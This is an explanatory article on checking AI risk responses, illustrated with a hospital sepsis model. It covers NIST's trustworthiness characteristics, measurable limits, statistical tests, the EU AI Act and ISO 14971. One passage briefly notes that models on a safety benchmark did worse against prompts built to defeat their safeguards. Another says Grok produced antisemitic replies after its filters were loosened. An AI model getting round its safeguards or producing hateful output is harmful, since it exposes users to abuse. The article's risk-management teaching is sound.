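# Checking AI risk responses against trustworthiness goals

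## Risk responses, trustworthiness characteristics and who asks for the check

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could do harm and deciding what to do about it. Deciding is difficult because a change that lowers one risk often raises another. An organisation therefore has to check a proposed fix against all its goals for the system (accuracy, privacy, fairness and so on), including those the fix was not meant to address.

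Suppose a hospital trains a model on 40,000 patient records to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A security review finds that an attacker with access to the model could work out whose records were used in training. The engineers retrain the model with random noise, which obscures the effect of any one record and lowers the privacy risk. But the noise also makes it harder for the model to learn from small groups. If only 300 of the records belong to patients with a rare blood disorder, the noise may hide the signs of sepsis in those patients, and the model starts to miss cases among them. The hospital has reduced a privacy risk but created a safety risk for one group of patients. A team that tested only for the privacy leak would miss the new risk and record the retraining as a success.

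The hospital is invented, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns of the same mechanism in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can in turn harm fairness. The problem is wider than privacy. In its yearly survey of the field, *Responsible AI* (2026), Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports recent experiments in which training techniques aimed at one goal consistently degraded others. It adds that no framework exists for handling such conflicts.

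### Risk and the four responses

NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the agency's practical playbook, defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If the hospital faces a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an attack that exposes all 40,000 patients, the average is 400 exposed patients a year. If it sees 20 sepsis cases a year among patients with the blood disorder, and the noise makes the model miss an additional one in ten, the average is two more missed cases a year. The product is useful for ranking risks of the same kind, but it can't determine whether 400 exposures are worse than two missed cases, and most of the hard decisions involve comparing different kinds of harm in this way.

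Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. According to NIST, industry practice, the organisation's values and the law all shape it. A film service can tolerate a bad recommendation every evening, but a hospital has much less tolerance for a sepsis model that misses cases. NIST advises devoting more oversight and money to risks where tolerance is low.

Once an organisation has identified a risk, it can respond in four ways: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it.

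Mitigating a risk means making the event less likely or less harmful. NIST's examples are lowering the top speed of self-driving vehicles and blocking recommendations of illicit content to minors. The hospital's noise is also mitigation. Because mitigation usually alters the system itself, it is the response most likely to have side effects, meaning unintended changes in a trustworthiness characteristic. Even the speed cap may have one, since a slow vehicle on a fast road can endanger the traffic behind it.

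Transferring a risk means making someone else bear it, typically through insurance, a warranty or a contract. The hospital might have the model's supplier agree to pay any privacy claims, but that would leave the patients whose records leak no better off.

Avoiding a risk means not building the system that creates it, switching that system off, or using a method without AI. xAI did this briefly in July 2025, when it suspended text responses from its chatbot Grok. According to Stanford HAI, an update had relaxed Grok's safety filters, and users soon shared antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. xAI removed the content, and the suspension stopped the harm but also made the text service unavailable. Avoidance can have other side effects. If the hospital drops its model and goes back to a nurse's checklist, the checklist will also miss some sepsis cases, and a comparison of the two options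 should include them.

Finally, an organisation can accept a risk. A shop whose chatbot sometimes recommends an out-of-stock product may reasonably decide that the annoyance doesn't justify the expense of a repair. Acceptance differs from neglect because somebody knew of the risk, compared it with the organisation's tolerance and made a decision. NIST advises organisations to document how they make such decisions.

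Residual risk is the risk that remains after the response. NIST defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks, including those an organisation has accepted, transferred or barely reduced, so buying insurance does not lower it. This definition suits the buyers and users of a system, who live with the remaining risk regardless of who pays for it. NIST wants them to be told about it. In the hospital case, doctors should learn that the lack of an alert from the model is less reassuring when the patient has the blood disorder.

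### The seven characteristics

Checking a risk response against "everything the organisation wants" requires a list of goals. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework provides one by naming seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system.

- Valid and reliable: there is objective evidence that the system does the job its makers intend, and it goes on doing that job without failure for a given time under given conditions. Accuracy belongs here, and so does robustness, the ability to keep performing when circumstances change.
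- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: the system withstands attacks, such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data. After an unexpected event it recovers, or at least fails gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
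- Explainable and interpretable: explainability concerns how the system arrived at an output, and interpretability what the output means to the person who has to use it.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over information about themselves. That includes facts nobody disclosed but which a model allows others to infer.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation deals with discrimination and harmful bias in the system. Balanced predictions are not enough for this, because a system with similar results for every demographic group may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

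NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other trustworthiness characteristics, and draws them as the base on which the others stand. NIST's reasoning is that a system that gives wrong answers, or fails on data unlike its training data, creates risks of its own wherever people rely on it. Security and privacy do not remove these risks. A sepsis model that guards its records perfectly and explains every warning clearly is still dangerous if the warnings are wrong. Validity and reliability are not sufficient, however, and NIST describes accurate but opaque systems as undesirable too. It draws accountability and transparency as a vertical box alongside all the other characteristics, since outsiders can hardly establish whether an opaque system is secure or fair.

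NIST also claims that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Suppose a system scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.6 for privacy on a common scale from 0 to 1, and a fix raises privacy to 0.9 but lowers accuracy to 0.5. The average rises from 0.65 to 0.70, while the lowest score falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Someone who judges by the average will therefore approve the fix, but someone who judges by the weakest characteristic will send it back. The case for the stricter rule is that a higher average doesn't help a person harmed by the weakest characteristic, such as a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed.

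Taken literally, though, the rule is too strong. No common scale of this kind exists, and NIST write that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting and that some matter more than others. They also speak repeatedly of "balancing" the characteristics, which implies giving up some of one for more of another. The rule is compatible with balancing if an organisation sets a minimum for each characteristic that matters in its setting and trades only above the minimums. NIST leave the choice of minimums to human judgement. They write that analysis can reveal that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that the choice depends on the values at stake and should be open and justifiable.

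An expert group set up by the European Commission published another list in 2019. Its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI set out seven requirements. People should keep control of an AI system and be able to oversee it. The system should be technically robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly, and be good for society and the environment. Finally, someone should be accountable for it. Much of this list matches NIST's but is grouped differently. For example, the guidelines put accuracy, safety and security under technical robustness and safety, and explainability under transparency.

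Two of the requirements have no counterpart among NIST's characteristics. Stanford HAI matched the main frameworks to a common set of goals, and linked human agency, human oversight and environmental sustainability to the European guidelines but not to NIST's framework. NIST does discuss human intervention, but as a means to safety and reliability. Suppose the hospital adds a second model that screens every warning and suppresses the doubtful ones before a doctor sees them. False alarms fall, and all seven NIST characteristics may hold steady or improve. But doctors now decide less and the computing uses more energy, and someone working only from NIST's list has nowhere to record either change.

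### Where the check belongs in NIST's framework

Besides the characteristics, the framework has a "Core" of four functions, which NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) names as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, who holds responsibility and how much risk it will tolerate. Map, Measure and Manage can each apply to a particular system. Mapping means describing the setting where people will use the system and identifying what could go wrong there. Measuring means testing the system for those problems and tracking the results. Managing means making decisions based on the findings.

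In Manage, the organisation first decides whether the system does its job well enough to go ahead, given its risks and the alternatives. It then ranks the risks, plans a response to the serious ones and documents the residual risk. A check of the response against every characteristic belongs between the last two steps, because the organisation can't document the remaining risk until it has measured the response's effects.

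NIST's playbook has no separate step for this check. The advice to assess a system against the characteristics and their trade-offs appears under the opening question, while the suggested actions for planning a response concern procedures, teams and record-keeping. An organisation could follow the items in order, test its system against all seven characteristics, apply a fix and release the system without repeating the tests. The hospital's missed sepsis cases would then go unnoticed before release. NIST recommends regular assessment throughout a system's life, including after deployment, so the hospital would probably discover the problem eventually, but only after the model had been used on real patients. The remedy is to take the changed system back through Measure before anyone approves the response.

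It is less obvious who should do this when one company builds the system and another uses it. The supplier can measure how much the noise reduces accuracy on its own test data, but only the hospital knows how many of its patients have the blood disorder. NIST observes that a developer and a deployer may see the same characteristic differently, and makes them jointly responsible for deciding whether and how to use AI.

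### Who asks for the check in late 2026

No US law requires companies in general to follow the NIST framework. NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST's website still carried a notice that a revision was in progress, and no new text appears to have come out since. None of the three subjects is itself one of the framework's seven trustworthiness characteristics, so that list could stay the same. The explanation of fairness seems the most likely to change, because it refers to equity and to demographic groups.

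On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and does not carry the older meaning of a hypothetical intellect beyond the human. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Agencies have mostly complied, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on government websites. In November, for example, NIST (2026) issued a draft report on attacks against "SI systems", while the risk framework keeps "AI" in its name. It is therefore worth searching for federal guidance under both terms.

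Federal prosecutors have given companies a reason to keep evidence of their checks. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies should be ready to explain which tools they use to track and mitigate risks, what they have authorised their AI to do, and how managers learn of incidents. The guidance creates no new legal duties and prescribes no testing method. But prosecutors may give credit for a risk-based programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and a company that never looked for side effects will find it harder to argue that it had such a programme. Bank examiners, who have their own framework for judging models, scrutinise them without waiting for a criminal case.

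The European Union has gone further and written duties into law, though the most relevant ones do not apply yet. The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including a risk management system under Article 9. These requirements were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. A sepsis model sold as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, so companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

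Customers and business partners can also ask for the check, and a certificate is a convenient form of evidence for them. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. NIST offers no certificate for its framework. In a 2025 survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible-AI practices, 33% named the NIST framework, and 60% named the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. The survey left out China, and naming a framework as an influence does not mean that an organisation tests every fix for side effects. Certification doesn't show this either, because auditors examine how the organisation manages AI and do not vouch for each model it sells. A hospital that buys from a certified supplier still needs to see how the sepsis model performed after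 the noise was added.

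## Turning each characteristic into a measurable limit

Privacy and fairness are too general to test as they stand. Before the hospital can find out whether the added noise did more harm than good, it has to choose a measure for each characteristic, meaning a number that stands for it in this particular system, and decide which values are acceptable. The work goes in this order:

1. Decide which characteristics matter for this use of the system, and to whom.
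2. Choose at least one measure for each of them.
3. Give each measure a limit, a target or both. A limit is a value that the system may not cross if anyone is to use it. A target is a value to aim at, which the organisation may trade against other goals.
4. Name the person who may change each number.
5. Write all of this down, with a date, before anyone tests a response.

A good way to begin is to list the people affected and what each could lose. Patients who develop sepsis lose most from a missed case. Each false alarm sends a nurse to a bedside unnecessarily. People whose records trained the model could lose privacy even if they never return as patients. Some characteristics will matter little for a particular system. Ferrario (2025) points out in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that detailed explanations are critical in intensive care but much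 less so for a spam filter. An organisation that leaves a characteristic out should record why, so that later readers know the omission was deliberate.

The people whose work a limit constrains should not have the power to change it. The engineers who add the noise want the retraining to succeed, so the hospital might give that power to its medical director. In a similar example of accountability from Stanford HAI, a platform names an owner for its recommendation system, defines thresholds for harm and documents who can approve a release.

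Once the EU AI Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will be legally required to set numerical limits before testing. The Act's risk management rules, which appear on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, require providers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

### Choosing the measures

Accuracy, the most familiar measure, can be nearly worthless when the condition being detected is rare. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well by telling everyone they are healthy. If 20 people in 10,000 have the disease, that program is right 99.8% of the time but misses all 20 cases. Other measures also have gaps,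 so most characteristics need more than one measure.

| Characteristic | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | Which kind of error occurs; rare cases barely count |
| Reliability | Missed cases: share of true cases the system fails to flag | False alarms; a system that flags everyone misses nobody |
| Reliability | False alarms: share of non-cases the system flags | Missed cases, and the share of alerts that are wrong |
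| Reliability | Calibration: gap between predicted risk and observed frequency | Whether the system can tell people apart; giving everyone the average risk scores perfectly |
| Reliability | Drop in performance on unfamiliar data | Changes that nobody thought to test |
| Safety | Harmful outcomes per 1,000 uses, by severity | Harms too rare to appear in the test, or that nobody traces to the system |
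| Security | Share of attempted attacks that succeed | Attacks that the testers did not try |
| Privacy | Epsilon, the strength of a differential privacy guarantee | How much a real attacker would learn; leaks by other routes, such as a stolen database |
| Privacy | Success of tests that try to identify people in the training data | Stronger attacks; a few exposed people behind a low average |
| Fairness | Ratio of selection rates between groups | Whether the selections were correct |
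| Fairness | Gap in error rates between groups | How high the rates are; 5% and 10% give the same gap as 30% and 35% |
| Explainability | Share of users who can work out from an explanation what would change the output | Whether the explanation reflects how the model really works |
| Accountability | Share of past outputs that staff can trace to a model version and a responsible person | Whether anyone put the mistakes right |

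Most of a model's alerts can be wrong even when its false alarm rate is low. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, and the model misses 10% of them and raises false alarms for 5% of the other patients. It produces 180 correct alerts and 490 false ones, so nearly three in four alerts are wrong. Calibration matters when doctors act on a predicted risk instead of an alert. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to have sepsis.

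All these figures depend on the test data, and NIST wants every accuracy figure to come with a realistic test set and details of the method. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of commonsense reasoning when the questions were in a regional dialect. For a hospital, the equivalent might be a second site with different laboratory equipment. Ordinary tests also leave out attacks. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model did worse when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards.

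Safety measures should count harm rather than error, because not every error causes harm. If a model misses a case of sepsis but a nurse spots it soon after, the patient may be fine. The hospital should also count deaths separately from delayed treatments, because a combined total could fall even as deaths rise. A test with no deaths is still weak evidence about rare harms, since no deaths in 1,000 uses is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

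Epsilon and identification tests are complementary measures of privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can change the output of a computation only slightly, and a smaller epsilon means a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds against any attack on that output, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but it describes the worst case and may overstate the real danger. An identification test shows what a particular attacker can do. The tester uses the model to try to tell which records were in the training data and which were not.

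The average result of such a test can be misleading. Suppose half of 1,000 records come from the training data, and the tester can identify ten of those with certainty but has to guess at the other 990. The tester will be right about 505 times, close to the 500 expected from guessing alone, yet ten patients, who may well be those with the most unusual records, have no protection. The hospital should therefore also ask how many individuals a tester can identify with near certainty.

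Explainability and accountability have no commonly used numerical measure. According to Stanford HAI, there is no standardised data for tracking explainability, fairness or privacy over time. An organisation can still run its own small tests. For explainability, the hospital could show 20 doctors a warning with its explanation and ask which change in the patient's readings would have cancelled the warning. For accountability, it could pick 50 old warnings at random and count how many its staff can trace to a model version and to the doctor who responded.

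### Limits or targets

If the share of missed cases among patients with the blood disorder is only a target, each new fix can raise it slightly in return for a gain elsewhere. After five such fixes the total increase may be large, although nobody decided to accept an increase that large. A limit prevents this, and an outsider can check it without knowing how the organisation weighs its goals.

Strict limits are inflexible. A limit of 15% on missed cases rules out a model that misses 15.1%, however much better it is at everything else, and an organisation that sets strict limits on every measure may find that no version of its system passes. Targets leave room for judgement and suit measures with no obvious point where a poor value becomes unacceptable, such as the share of doctors who can use an explanation.

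Limits make sense where the harm is serious or hard to reverse, and where the people who would bear a loss don't share in the gain. Elsewhere, a target is usually enough. A measure can also have both a limit and a target. The hospital might reject any model that misses more than 15% of sepsis cases in the group, and aim for a miss rate of 8%. The European Commission's text of Article 9 of the AI Act requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, which suggests setting a separate limit for each hazard.

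### Where the numbers come from

The law seldom sets a numerical limit. *Article 15* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and makes providers declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. *Recital 74* (European Commission) ties the level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure and leave the hard value judgements to providers. The Act is no more precise about fairness. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, finds that the Act's bias rules mostly concern the data that go into a system, and apply to its outputs only if the system keeps learning after release.

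Under the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

But the rule is losing its official backing. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The US Office of Personnel Management has since removed references to them from its rules for federal hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate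 Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports, though none appears to have come out by early December. An employer can still calculate the ratio and choose 0.8 as its limit, but if it adopted that number only because of the guidelines, it now needs another reason.

Sector standards may be more specific, and NIST advises aligning AI safety work with existing practice in fields such as transport and health care. For example, a hospital that already has a maximum time from suspected sepsis to treatment can use it to set a limit on late warnings.

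If neither the law nor the sector sets a limit, the natural baseline is the performance of the process that the system replaces. If the nurse's checklist misses 18% of sepsis cases among patients with the blood disorder, a limit of 15% guarantees some improvement. The comparison is fair only if the hospital measures the checklist and the model on similar patients. The limit also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, whereas one that only supports visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate. Someone still has to decide whether to compare the detector with an average dermatologist or with the best. If a system does something entirely new, there is no earlier process to compare it with, so the organisation has to decide directly how much harm it would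 accept.

Consultation helps with that decision. Few patients can name an acceptable rate of missed cases, but many could say how many unnecessary blood tests they would accept to catch one more case of sepsis. Engineers can turn the answer into a weight, for example by penalising a missed case 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that any such weight assumes a patient's death can be weighed against a health service's efficiency, which some people reject. Those people can ask for a limit on missed cases instead.

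### When the data cannot settle the matter

Suppose the hospital adopts the 15% limit for patients with the blood disorder. For testing, it has kept two years of sepsis cases from this group, 40 in all, out of the training data. The retrained model misses eight of them, or 20%. That seems to break the limit, but with so few cases, some of the misses may be due to chance.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One way to find it is to discard the true rates that would make eight missed cases surprising. At a true rate of 10%, the model would miss four of 40 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so eight is about two standard deviations above the average. At 35%, it would miss 14 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so eight is about two standard deviations below. The interval therefore runs from about 10% to about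 35%. The 15% limit lies inside it, so the hospital can't show whether the model meets the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 15% would miss eight or more of 40 cases about one time in four.

The hospital could have foreseen this. With 40 cases, only zero or one missed case shows that a model meets the limit, and only 11 or more show that it breaks it. Anything from two to ten is inconclusive. With 200 cases, 20 missed would show that the model meets the limit, and 40 would show that it breaks it. But at 20 cases a year, one hospital would need ten years to collect that many, so it would have to pool its cases with those of other hospitals and make sure that the hospitals have similar patients and equipment.

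Until then, someone has to bear the risk of a wrong decision, and the hospital should decide who when it sets the limit. If it requires proof that a model meets the limit, it will reject many good models. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass a test on 40 cases only about 8% of the time. If it rejects a model only on proof that it breaks the limit, a model with a true rate of 20% would pass about 84% of the time. The US hiring guidelines lean towards the second approach. Under them, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. This protects employers from accusations based on chance, but in a hospital it would put patients at risk from models that break the limit.

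For a harm as serious as missed sepsis, the hospital should treat a limit as unmet unless it has evidence that the model meets it. It can still use the model for other patients, keep the nurse's checklist for those with the blood disorder, and record the result as "not shown" until more cases come in.

### Declaring a trustworthiness profile

An organisation can collect its commitments in a single document. Ferrario calls such a collection a "trustworthiness profile" and each commitment in it a "contract", a term borrowed from earlier work by Jacovi and colleagues. One of Ferrario's examples is to keep accuracy above 90%, and another is to keep false alarms at or below 7.5% across demographic groups. For the hospital, a profile might look like this:

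| Measure | Limit | Target | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sepsis cases, all patients | 10% | 6% | Medical director |
| Missed sepsis cases, patients with the blood disorder | 15% | 8% | Medical director |
| False alarms | None | 5% | Head of nursing |
| Training records a tester can identify with near certainty | 0 in 1,000 | None | Privacy officer |
| Doctors who can use an explanation | None | 16 of 20 | Head of intensive care |

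No standard exists for wording these commitments, and the wording makes a large difference. "Accuracy above 90%" does not specify which patients count or over what period. Ferrario also gives the much tighter example of 99.9% uptime over any 30-day period, with no single outage longer than ten minutes. The percentage alone would allow a single 43-minute outage, which the second condition rules out. A commitment on missed cases should likewise name the group, the period and the test data, and specify what happens if the result is uncertain.

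Ferrario asks a philosophical question about when an AI system remains the same system after retraining, and proposes that it does if it keeps the same function, profile and level of trustworthiness. On this view, a sepsis model whose trustworthiness has fallen after retraining is no longer the system that the hospital approved, which is a good reason not to carry over the old approval. But Ferrario combines all the commitments into one overall level, so two parcel-sorting machines can count as identical even if one is less safe than the other. An organisation that wants to detect side effects has to keep the commitments separate. Ferrario offers an argument with examples, and whether declared profiles lead to better decisions in practice remains untested.

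### How this step goes wrong

Teams often measure whatever is easy. Standard software reports accuracy automatically, while counting delayed treatments means following patients for weeks. Almost all leading AI developers publish results on tests of capability, but Stanford HAI found that few publish results on tests of responsible AI. Convenience may be part of the reason, though poor results would also be a reason not to publish. If a characteristic matters and has no measure yet, the profile should list it as untested, because readers could easily mistake a blank for a pass.

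Another failure is to set the limit after seeing the results. If the retrained model misses 17% of cases and nobody has fixed a limit, a team under pressure to release it can easily persuade itself that anything under 20% is fine. Teams can misuse the choice of measure in the same way. Some fairness measures are mathematically incompatible, and Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which developers pick whichever one makes their system look fair. A late change to a limit can be legitimate, for instance if the hospital discovers that the nurse's checklist misses far fewer cases than it had assumed. The named owner should then make the change and report the results under both the old and new limits.

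An overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 sepsis cases, of which 40 are patients with the blood disorder. If the model misses eight of the 40 and 48 of the other 960, the overall miss rate is 5.6%, well within the 10% limit, but the rate for patients with the blood disorder is 20%. Separate results for each group reveal this difference, but only if the test data contain enough people from each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test set can have the right proportions of women and of black patients and still represent black women badly.

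Splitting the results into ever smaller groups doesn't solve the problem either, because smaller groups have wider intervals. With 20 groups, about one of the 95% intervals will miss the true rate by chance. The hospital should therefore choose its groups in advance and start with those that a response is most likely to harm. If the response is to add noise, those are patients with rare conditions.

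## Checking one response against every characteristic

With its limits in writing, the hospital can test the noise and the alternatives to it. A table keeps the work in order, with a row for each response and a column for each characteristic. The team fills each cell in three steps: it predicts the effect, measures the system before and after the response, and compares the result with the limit. For the hospital's privacy risk, the predictions might look like this:

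| Response | Reliability | Safety | Security | Accountability | Explainability | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigate: retrain with noise | Worse for rare conditions | More late treatment in that group | No change | No change | Perhaps worse | Better | Worse for rare conditions |
| Transfer: supplier pays privacy claims | No change | No change | No change | Better, if the contract names who answers for a leak | No change | No change | No change |
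| Avoid: return to the nurse's checklist | More missed cases | More late treatment | Better, with no model to attack | No change | Better, since a nurse can give reasons | Better, once every copy of the model is gone | Unknown |
| Accept: keep the present model | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Published research can help with the predictions. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, considers five goals: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimation. For every pair, the paper describes how work on one goal can damage the other. For example, differential privacy can amplify biases in the training data.

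A cell marked "no change" is also a prediction. The hospital can settle most cells in the transfer and acceptance rows by reasoning, because the model stays the same, but it has to run tests for the noise row.

### Measuring before and after

With the measures from the hospital's profile, the results for the noise might be:

| Measure | Predicted | Before | After | Limit or target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
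| Missed sepsis cases, all patients | Slightly worse | 4.8% | 5.6% | Limit 10%, target 6% | Meets both |
| Missed sepsis cases, patients with the blood disorder | Worse | 4 of 40 | 8 of 40 | Limit 15%, target 8% | Limit not shown |
| False alarms | No change | 5% | 7% | Target 5% | Misses target |
| Training records a tester can identify with near certainty | Better | 10 in 1,000 | 0 in 1,000 | Limit 0 in 1,000 | Meets limit |
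| Doctors who can use an explanation | Perhaps worse | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Target 16 of 20 | Just below target |

The noise met the privacy limit, but the results in the other rows are more worrying. Missed cases doubled among patients with the blood disorder, though there were too few cases for the hospital to tell whether the true rate is within the limit. The change among the doctors involves only two people and could easily be chance. False alarms rose although the team expected no change, and at 7% nurses would make almost 200 more unnecessary visits for every 10,000 patients. This wrong prediction suggests that the team has misunderstood how the noise affects the model, which is a reason to look for other effects it hasn't thought of.

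The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes between the two measurements. The team should test both models on the same patients. It should also keep the alert threshold fixed, because lowering it would reduce missed cases but increase false alarms, and so could hide the effect of the noise. Retraining also involves chance, so two runs with identical settings can produce models that miss different patients. The hospital should therefore test the exact version it plans to use.

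If the hospital keeps the nurse's checklist for patients with the blood disorder and uses the noisy model for everyone else, that is a new response and needs its own row.

### Avoiding, transferring and accepting

Avoidance needs measuring too, because the nurse's checklist also misses cases. If the hospital sees 500 sepsis cases a year, and the checklist misses 12% of them while the present model misses 4.8%, going back to the checklist would raise the number of missed cases from 24 to 60 a year. NIST advises organisations to consider workable alternatives without AI. Organisations should test the alternative in the same way as the model, with separate results for each group. In this example, the checklist misses 18% of cases among patients with the blood disorder, so for them it may be no worse than the noisy model.

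Transferring the privacy risk makes the supplier pay for leaks but doesn't reduce the harm they cause. A tester can still identify ten records in 1,000, so a cell that failed before the contract still fails after it. Having to pay for every leak does give the supplier a reason to prevent them. If it changes the model to do so, that change is mitigation, and the hospital should test it as such.

Contracts can also have side effects. The supplier might insist on receiving patient data to investigate claims, or forbid the hospital to discuss faults in public. Either clause would damage a characteristic that the contract was not meant to address. NIST recommends reviewing insurance policies, warranties and contracts for legal and oversight requirements, and reviewers can look for clauses like these at the same time.

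Accepting the risk changes nothing in the system, so the "before" figures still apply. Acceptance needs a reason that someone else can check, so "The risk is low" is not enough. A checkable reason would be "A tester could identify ten records in 1,000, only staff can reach the model, and the noise would cause about four more missed sepsis cases a year", because a reader can dispute each part of it. However, the hospital's own limit is zero identifiable records, so nobody can accept the present model unless the privacy officer first changes the limit and explains why.

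### Two rules that require the check

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider the "effects and possible interaction resulting from the combined application of the requirements". The Act's requirements for these systems include data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider that strengthens one of them therefore has to consider the effect on the others. The provider must then ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

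The wording gives providers a lot of discretion. They must give interactions "due consideration", which is weaker than a duty to measure them, and the article does not define "acceptable". Its requirements also differ from NIST's seven characteristics. Explainability, for instance, appears only as part of transparency and human oversight. A provider could technically comply with a page of discussion and no test results, but it would have little to show a regulator who asked why the residual risk was acceptable.

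ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, is more exact. After each risk control, the manufacturer has to review whether "new hazards or hazardous situations are introduced" and whether the control affects risks already estimated. Any new or increased risk then goes through the same process as the original one. If the noise makes the sepsis model miss patients with a rare disorder, the manufacturer has to treat those misses as a new risk and control them, perhaps with a lower alert threshold for that group. The lower threshold will cause more false alarms, so the manufacturer reviews that change too. The process stops when the manufacturer finds no new or increased risk that still needs control.

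But the standard covers fewer harms than Article 9. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, so it would cover the missed sepsis but not a leaked diagnosis that injured nobody. Article 9 includes risks to fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination. Neither rule lists insurance as a way to control a risk. Both put safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training.

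The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, did not change the text of Article 9. However, it allows the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 for AI in certain regulated products, if the law governing the product protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. Until it does, a company that makes such products would be unwise to drop either check.

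### Testing for "not unacceptably worse"

Most responses make at least one trustworthiness characteristic slightly worse, and the organisation has to decide how large a decline it will accept. Suppose a bank's fraud detector catches 90% of fraudulent payments. The bank plans to change the detector to make it harder to attack, and decides before testing the change that it will tolerate a fall of up to 3 percentage points in the detection rate. In the test, the rate falls to 88.5%, which is within that limit.

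A fall of 1.5 points seems to pass easily. But both rates come from samples, and the true fall could be larger. If the bank tested each version on a separate sample of 1,000 fraudulent payments, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.95 points for the first rate and 1.01 for the second. Together they give

√(0.95² + 1.01²) ≈ 1.38 points.

Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of 2.3 points for a one-sided 95% bound. Adding this to the observed fall gives 3.8 points. If the true fall were 3.8 points, the bank would see a fall this small only about one time in 20, so it can rule out anything larger with reasonable confidence. It can't rule out a fall of between 3 and 3.8 points, so the check fails. With 3,000 payments in each sample, the margin shrinks to 1.3 points, the bound drops to 2.8, and the same observed fall passes.

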